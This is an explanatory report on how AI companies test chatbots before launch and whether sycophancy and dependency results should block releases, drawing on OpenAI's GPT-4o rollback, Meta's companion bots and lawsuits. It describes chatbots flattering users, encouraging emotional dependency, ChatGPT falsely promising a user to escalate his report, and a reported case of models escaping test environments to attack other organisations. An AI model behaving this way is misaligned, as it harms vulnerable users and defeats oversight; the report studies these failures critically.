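# Should AI developers' own safety and dependency tests decide whether a product launches?

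## How a chatbot is tested before release

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Their developers revise or replace these models several times a year and test new versions before releasing them to the general public. Many of the tests concern competence, such as in mathematics and coding, or misuse, such as for weapons and fraud. Newer tests examine how the chatbot affects its users, including whether it flatters them into bad decisions or encourages lonely people to rely on it in place of friends and family. The company that built the model usually also designs these tests, runs them and decides how a poor result affects the launch.

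### From base model to chatbot

Much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI tests its chatbots before release comes from its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explains why the company released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and withdrew it days later. The post describes training as a series of stages.

Engineers begin with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to one with more questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and adjust it so that its output comes closer to them. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and engineers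 adjust the model to make the higher-rated kind of response more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely.

The rating is therefore important. OpenAI bases it on several "reward signals" that measure whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. One signal may come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Someone also has to decide how much each signal counts.

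A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. A user submits a business plan with a serious flaw. Reply A points out the flaw and scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval. Reply B praises the plan and scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, A gets a total of 0.80 and B gets 0.58, so training pushes the model towards candour. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.74. Training then pushes the model towards praise, even though nobody at the company chose flattery and both signals still measure the same things.

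OpenAI believes that in April 2025 a new signal based on thumbs ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. Using the ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, was mostly surprised that the company seemed to be training on the ratings for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. Anthropic also trains on human preferences. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, it describes combining feedback from real people with material it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character.

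OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. The company's engineers often try out many small training adjustments separately and then combine them into a single model. Adjustments that look fine alone can interact badly, and only tests on the combined model will catch that.

### The four kinds of check

In May 2025 OpenAI sorted its pre-release checks into four categories.

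Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, and because every version of the model gets the same prompts, a drop in the score stands out. They can also include situations that rarely come up in ordinary use. However, they can only catch problems that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI had instructed its models in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, but its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy.

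In expert spot checks, experienced staff talk to the new model and form a view of it, a practice OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". They can notice odd behavior that no test dataset covers. But their impressions have no error bars, may differ between testers, and are hard to weigh against a chart of improving numbers. Testers also have their own preoccupations, and may focus on tone when the problem is elsewhere.

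Safety evaluations check whether the model meets OpenAI's "safety bar". They focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking dangerous instructions. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. For the most capable models, it added tests for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also used "red teaming" on these models, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

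In the last check, an A/B test, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and patterns of use with those of other users. It is the only one of the four checks in which ordinary people bring their own problems to the model. It is also technically a small launch, because these people get the new version before the company has decided whether to release it.

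In 2025, the A/B test mainly measured approval, which is a poor guide to this kind of harm. A user may well press thumbs-up after a chatbot assures them that their divorce was entirely the other person's fault. Usage figures are no better, because use rises both when people find a chatbot more useful and when they cannot stop using it.

Rare problems are also hard to measure before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A hypothetical trial that gave the new version to 10,000 people would include about 15 of them, and chance alone would often move that count by four in either direction. An increase of a quarter caused by the new version would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. By November 2025 OpenAI was using A/B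 tests to estimate how often the model gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations, but it acknowledged in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that these estimates have "wide error bars" because such cases are rare. The company keeps measuring after launch, when there is far more traffic, so the most precise evidence about real use arrives too late to inform the launch decision.

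In May 2025, OpenAI applied the word "blocking", meaning able to stop a launch, only to its safety evaluations. It had used its tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop launches, and it did not say whether a bad result on the suicide and health questions would have been enough to stop one. People made the launch decision using offline scores, expert impressions and A/B results. The blocking tests mostly addressed the risk that a user was an attacker, and largely left out the risk that the chatbot would mislead a well-meaning user by agreeing with everything.

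OpenAI has since widened its testing. In the same May 2025 post, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. That October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes separate emotional-reliance tests for users under 18. Anthropic says it has tested Claude for sycophancy since 2022, before Claude's first public release.

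### Sycophancy and dependency

Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would benefit them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, includes the cause in its definition, describing a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers. State attorneys general used much the same wording in a letter to AI companies in December 2025, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). Anthropic's definition is easier to use in testing because a reader can judge from a transcript whether a reply was honest and useful, but would have to examine the model's training to work out why it produced that reply.

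A chatbot can be sycophantic towards a user who has formed no attachment to it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job and put his savings into a shop that is likely to have few customers. It replies, "Brilliant. Most people never find the courage. Hand in your notice on Monday." He may lose his savings if he follows this advice, even though he doesn't open the app again for a month.

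Dependency is unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, or reliance on it, that interferes with a person's relationships, judgement or obligations. OpenAI calls this "emotional reliance" and distinguishes it from healthy engagement by signs such as exclusive attachment to the model that harms relationships with real people. For example, a woman might talk to a chatbot every evening and stop returning her friends' calls. She asks it whether she was right to shout at her sister. "No," it answers, "you were unfair, and you owe her an apology. But bring these things to me first, before your friends. I'm here every night." This reply could pass a test for sycophancy because the verdict is honest and probably unwelcome, but the invitation to confide in the chatbot first deepens her isolation.

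In OpenAI's published example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

Sycophancy can contribute to dependency, since constant agreement can help make a chatbot more attractive than a friend. But sycophancy can be seen in a single reply, while dependency develops in a person and may build up over weeks of replies that are individually harmless or even good. Anthropic treated dependency as a separate category when it analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for statements such as "I can't get through my day without you." A test before release can show whether a model's replies encourage dependency, but not how many people will become dependent.

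### System cards, and what a bad result is for

Developers publish results like these in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its safety tests. The GPT-5.1 card of November 2025 is a short one, at four pages. Its main table gives scores for five model versions in thirteen categories, from harassment to emotional reliance, and later tables cover attempts to trick the model and requests that include images. Cards can also change after launch. OpenAI corrected some of the health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card nearly three weeks after publishing it. In May 2025 the company said it produced cards for "big new launches", which left out the smaller updates that can also change how a chatbot treats people.

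The GPT-5.1 card compares versions in thirteen categories but sets no pass mark for any of them. It records slight regressions on emotional reliance in models that OpenAI released anyway. Technologists at Georgetown Law had already written in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it used internally to decide when a model was ready. Their open questions included what the threshold for the April update had been and who had authorised its release.

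A candidate model may do worse than its predecessor on a sycophancy or dependency test, for example by giving lonely users worse replies, even though people in the A/B test prefer it. The company could delay the launch until it has fixed the problem, treat the result as one consideration among several and perhaps launch, or launch regardless and publish the score in the system card. Which of these should it do?

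OpenAI has generally treated safety test results as informing a launch decision, not settling it. On a web page of safety scores, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company describes the results as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". This is in slight tension with its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, though how much depends on how the company interprets that promise.

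State attorneys general in the United States want testing to be mandatory. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent thirteen companies a letter calling for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*. They want the companies to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reported. In October 2026, eight states filed suits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

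Outside evaluators argue that someone other than the developer should first check whether the tests are any good. The research organisation Transluce agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

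Defenders of user choice would leave more of the decision to the adults who use the product. They argue that it is legitimate to want a warm, agreeable chatbot, and that a company that blocks one because of a test score is imposing its own taste on its customers. Anthropic's experience suggests this worry has some substance. The company trained its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back harder against users, and found in testing that the pushback "can sometimes feel excessive to the user".

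## Warnings and test results that did not stop a launch

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI built many candidate versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe. It picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users were also more likely to come back to HH daily.

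HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. One member said the team thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

The update had good numbers, but expert testers had an unfavourable impression of it. By OpenAI's own account, it considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because the users in the trial had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came quickly. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions included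 in every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The company later called the launch "the wrong call". This is the best-documented case of a launch that went ahead despite a warning, because the company has admitted both the warning and the mistake.

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A Slack channel about sycophancy suggests that staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy but never recorded it as a finding of the hands-on tests. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy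 in GPT-4o for a while.

Still, the company's post gives the impression of a vague unease, whereas the Times's sources describe a specific fault, the same one users later complained about. Those sources are unnamed and spoke months later, when the outcome of the launch was known, so they may remember the warning as more specific than it was. The dated Slack messages would settle how specific it was.

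The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI might release very little if it held back every version that struck some tester as slightly off. It is harder to defend launching without first testing that impression. A team that suspects a model of flattery can write a few hundred prompts to which the honest answer is unwelcome, run the old and new versions on them, and count how often each gives the flattering answer instead. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, according to the Times, and Anthropic already had one. With HH, OpenAI therefore both overruled its experts and lacked a test that could have shown whether they were right.

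When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was still sycophantic. OpenAI told the public that this version had "more balanced responses", and it was probably more balanced than HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

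OpenAI's decision to keep GG as the default model for hundreds of millions of people gets less attention than the HH launch, but in one respect it is the clearer example of a company accepting a known problem. When OpenAI launched HH, its leaders could point to happy users and uncertain testers, but they kept GG in place after the chief executive had publicly acknowledged its fault. In OpenAI's defence, every alternative had drawbacks, and the company still had no good way to compare the older versions for sycophancy.

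The harm from either version is hard to measure. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A count of known cases does not show how common such crises were or which version contributed to them, and the dates do not support blaming HH alone. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI places his death on the day of a public talk by Altman. A recording of the talk was available by 15 April, so by that account Raine died more than a week before OpenAI released HH. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that the world's fate was in his hands, had his crisis in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. If the model contributed in both cases, the problem affected several versions.

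### Findings that stayed outside the launch process

OpenAI had other signs of trouble before it released HH. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this made the company aware of the behaviour. But OpenAI could not tell how many such conversations there were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

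OpenAI also had research directly relevant to the launch decision. In May 2024 it demonstrated a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, which sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers with early access began thanking the chatbot more often, and when the testing ended some told it, "I'll miss you." These reactions prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing. That autumn, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month.

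The voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, it was a reason to examine more closely a version of the model that users returned to more often. According to the Times, frequent return counted in HH's favour in OpenAI's decision about it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its process for approving releases.

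Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. He reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own tools for detecting harmful replies repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent Brooks. According to Florida's complaint, Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI. Adler describes this promise as false.

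One extreme conversation is weak evidence of how the tools perform on ordinary ones, where they might raise many false alarms. Adler's result also doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag while Brooks was still talking to the chatbot. It does suggest that engineers could test a candidate model before launch by simulating long conversations between it and a user who is losing touch with reality, then counting the flags the tools raise.

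OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025 while it was still developing better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. If those figures are right, about two more months of work would have removed most of the poor replies in the launch version.

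But holding back a flawed model can leave a worse one in use. If GPT-5 had been delayed, people would have spent those two months talking to GPT-4o. According to the Times, GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o from the start and pushed back more against delusional thinking. When the children's media charity Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two that October, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation.

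OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 despite slight regressions on emotional reliance. By then the company had a way to consider such findings in its launch decisions, which it had lacked in April.

Outside groups can usually test a consumer product only once the public can use it. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections and a chatbot that behaved less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, draws on more than 4,000 test prompts from before and after the change. The product still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable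 risk for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. It published this about seven weeks after the announcement and had no power to make OpenAI comply.

### The May 2024 launch of GPT-4o

The most serious accusation against OpenAI's leaders concerns the original launch of GPT-4o, almost a year before HH. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company learned in early 2024 that Google would release an updated model that spring and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. The state claims that OpenAI spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months, and that Altman overruled safety staff in person when they asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe". According to the complaint, OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests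 for catastrophic risks, also admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

OpenAI had not replied to the Associated Press when the agency reported the lawsuit (published in Fortune as *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). The closest thing to a response in the complaint is a quotation from Altman's talk in April 2025, where he argued that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them step by step "while the stakes are relatively low". This general argument for launching early and learning from use does not address whether he refused his staff more time.

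These are allegations that the court had not tested when Florida filed. The state pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means it believes the claims but does not know them first-hand. Its source for the after-party remark is a July 2024 news article, so the complaint should not count as independent confirmation of that reporting.

Even if all of this is true, its link to the harms in the rest of the lawsuit is weaker than Florida implies. The state says the rushed tests were for catastrophic risks, and a preparedness team with six more months would have had no particular reason to check whether the model flattered people. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o after its launch, so the model that Raine and Brooks used in spring 2025 differed from the one that staff had a week to test. Although the allegation is evidence of how OpenAI's leaders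 treated a request for more time, it gives little reason to think that more time would have protected these users.

Florida describes two earlier episodes that are in some ways more troubling. It alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, but when board members asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of them. At the same meeting, Altman allegedly failed to mention that the company had released a product without completing a required safety review. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI had no rule that a complaint about tone, as in the case of HH, should stop a launch, but if Florida's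 allegations are accurate, it also launched without completing a review that it did require.

Release dates have also reportedly outweighed warnings about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security around the company's models. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

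### Meta's companion chatbots

While OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, Meta staff were arguing about companion chatbots, which the company released in early 2024. Most of what the public knows about this argument comes from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained in a lawsuit over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries the Reuters report on these documents.

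In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. He did not think this "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. In February an unnamed employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also opposed such characters and wanted to keep explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers.

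The safety staff lost on other points. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy as a matter of choice and non-censorship. In March, one employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meanwhile, colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the approach was unwise and asked whether the company really wanted its products to be known for this.

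Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic characters. The messages do support him on both instructions, though only second-hand, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. Stone's reply does not resolve the dispute over parental controls.

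Later events suggest that the instructions were not enough. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters, something both the safety staff and, reportedly, Zuckerberg had wanted to prevent. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's official guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the guidelines were a mistake and that it was changing them. In January 2026, about two years after its own staff had objected, it removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

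A company can prohibit a chatbot from doing something and still release one that does it, and only testing the finished product will reveal the gap. Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, reports that Damon McCoy, a computer scientist testifying as an expert, told the court that internal documents pointed to this problem at Meta. He said the company had released chatbot features without testing them properly. McCoy was interpreting documents he had not written, and the other side can contest his opinion.

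Meta had outside warnings too. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey says that he cautioned it in 2023 against "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering the effect on young people, and that Meta disregarded this. His prediction was broadly correct, but it was about chatbots in general and gave Meta's engineers nothing specific to fix.

### Warnings that changed or delayed a product

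Companies do sometimes act on warnings. One of the earliest cases at OpenAI dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The company already let outside developers build on its language model, and one of the apps that used it was Replika, which let people create AI friends. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they relied on their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

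Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model herself by asking it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She and others argued in memos and on Slack that it was risky to let Replika use the technology. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

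Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was recalling events from five years earlier, but the documented policy change is consistent with her account. The ban on erotic content addressed only part of her concern. She was worried about the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back, which they can do without erotic content. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024.

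In October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would lift its ban on erotica and allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, he gave his staff no notice. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing.

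OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead regardless. Employees had raised similar concerns, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships.

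In testing, the software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let some 12 million of them into erotic chats. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the software misclassified roughly 10% of users overall. The 12% figure is the relevant one here because misclassifying a child as an adult removes a protection, while the opposite error only denies an adult a feature.

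OpenAI postponed the feature from December 2025 to early 2026, then indefinitely in March. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

Safety findings were only part of what stopped this launch. The council's vote did not stop it, since OpenAI still meant to proceed in January. Over the following weeks, other obstacles emerged or grew. Engineers found that training data with sexual content led the models to produce illegal scenarios as well, which they struggled to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company said it wanted to focus on other products first. Without the investors' doubts and the competing projects,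 the experts' objection and the 12% error rate might not have been enough to stop the launch.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the feature, and the company dismissed her in January. TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the dismissal came after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination and was unrelated to any concerns she had raised. On that evidence, her case should not be counted as a suppressed warning.

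Meta may also have had a product that failed a test and stayed unreleased. In February 2026, during the New Mexico trial, Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If Meta held the product back because of the result, the testing worked as it should. But companies drop products for many other reasons, so the failed test alone does not prove why Meta didn't release it.

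Anthropic has made the broadest pause so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped general releases of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. The pause has a commercial cost, and it shows that a developer can wait despite competition. But the filters are meant to stop people from using Claude to harm others. None of the cases here involves a developer that finished a chatbot, found that it flattered its users or made them dependent, and withheld it for that reason alone. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH comes closest, but HH had already launched.

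### How the cases come to light

The public hears about launch decisions mainly when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show that companies usually ignore warnings. A company explains itself after an embarrassment, an employee talks to a reporter, or a plaintiff's lawyers pick out the emails that help their client. When a safety team raises a problem and engineers fix it before launch, there is little reason for anyone to sue or leak. OpenAI discarded several GPT-4o candidates in spring 2025, some of them possibly because they failed a safety test, and they got little press attention.

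To illustrate how large the distortion can be, with invented numbers, suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings over several years, acts on 80 and overrules 20. Lawsuits and reporters reveal ten of the overruled warnings but only two of those the company acted on. The public then knows of 12 warnings, of which the company overruled ten, or 83%, compared with 20% of all the warnings it received.

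The known cases are also skewed in the other direction, because harm from dependency is often slow and private. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers to talk to a chatbot is unlikely to sue, and may not think that anything has happened to him. Warnings that preceded this sort of harm could be more numerous than the known cases suggest, and much less visible than warnings that preceded a death.

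The companies also control much of the evidence. New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of refusing to hand over all of its internal records about its chatbots, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta also declined to consent to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who claimed that its legal team had interfered with internal research on young people's safety. Meta argued that neither the records nor his testimony was relevant to the case.

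Company lawyers may have edited even the documents that reach the court. MLex (2026) describes a 2023 chat in which Instagram staff who worked on teenagers' wellbeing reacted as company lawyers edited their presentation. The lawyers replaced the statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" with one that they "care deeply" about it. "Shoot, she's tearing apart some of our strongest slides," one employee wrote. The slides concerned social media, not chatbots, and lawyers edit documents at every large company. But anyone who read only the final version would have underestimated how worried the staff believed teenagers and parents were.

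The cases support a limited conclusion with some confidence. OpenAI has admitted that favourable user ratings outweighed an expert warning that turned out to be right, and Meta's messages indicate that its leaders rejected at least one protection that safety staff had pushed for. The cases don't show how often this happens. Estimating that would require a company's full list of launch decisions, including every warning that proved mistaken and every release that a test quietly delayed.

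## What it means for an evaluation to bind a decision

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as "blocking concerns", but a company can block a launch more or less firmly. Suppose engineers agree that a new version of a chatbot fails if it praises more than five of 100 reckless plans, and it then praises eight. What happens next depends on which of six rules the company follows.

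| Force of the test | What happens after the failure |
|---|---|
| Tracked | Engineers record the result and the launch goes ahead. |
| Published | The company also prints the result in the system card, where outsiders can criticise it. |
| Weighed with other evidence | The people who decide on the launch must consider the result, but can go ahead without explaining why. |
| Blocking unless someone gives reasons | The launch stops unless the people who decide on it write down why they are going ahead. |
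| Blocking unless a named authority waives it | The launch stops unless a particular person or committee, chosen in advance, signs a waiver. |
| Blocking without exception | The launch stops until a version passes. |

The biggest difference is between weighing a test result and letting it block a launch, because blocking changes the default when a committee can't agree from launching the model to holding it. When a company only weighs results, a safety researcher who wants to stop a launch has to persuade the people in charge, often despite a planned release date and data showing that users are happy. If a failed test blocks the launch, the product team has to persuade them instead.

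The order in the table is only approximate. A published score can put more pressure on a company than one that executives consider privately, because journalists and competitors will read it. Requiring written reasons achieves little if "users like it" is good enough. The strictest rule also isn't always the safest. Suppose a company urgently needs to replace a model that has started giving out suicide methods, but the repaired version praises nine of the 100 reckless plans, up from four with the old one. A rule without exceptions would block the replacement and keep the more dangerous model in use.

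### Thresholds, rule changes and penalties

The effect of a blocking rule also depends on when the company set the threshold, who can rewrite the rule, and what happens if the company breaks it.

A team that sees eight failures before it has agreed on a limit can set it at ten, even if everyone is honest. They may reread the eight replies and decide that three were harmless.

Even a threshold fixed in advance leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, has staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated tests beforehand, but leaves the decision about whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards to "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a similar policy, uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. If a model sets off an alert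 and the company concludes that the danger is still distant, it may move the threshold. This can be sensible, since people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too early, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the model's results.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt more cautiously in February 2026. Once a model could do a certain amount of AI research by itself, the company's policy at the time required a written case about the risks of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its history of the policy that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a risk report on the model anyway.

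A rule hardly binds a company if the head of product can change it on the morning of a launch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. A company that publishes every version can still relax its rules, but it will find it hard to do so unnoticed.

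Breaking a voluntary rule usually has minor consequences for the developer. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. The delay did no obvious harm, and rushed tests can be worse than late ones. Anthropic disclosed the delay and argued that the extra days had produced better tests, but it also responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months.

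Anthropic has since added some checks. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures. The firm doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

### Whether a bad result would have changed the decision

The most direct way to tell whether a test binds a decision is to ask whether a bad result would have changed it.

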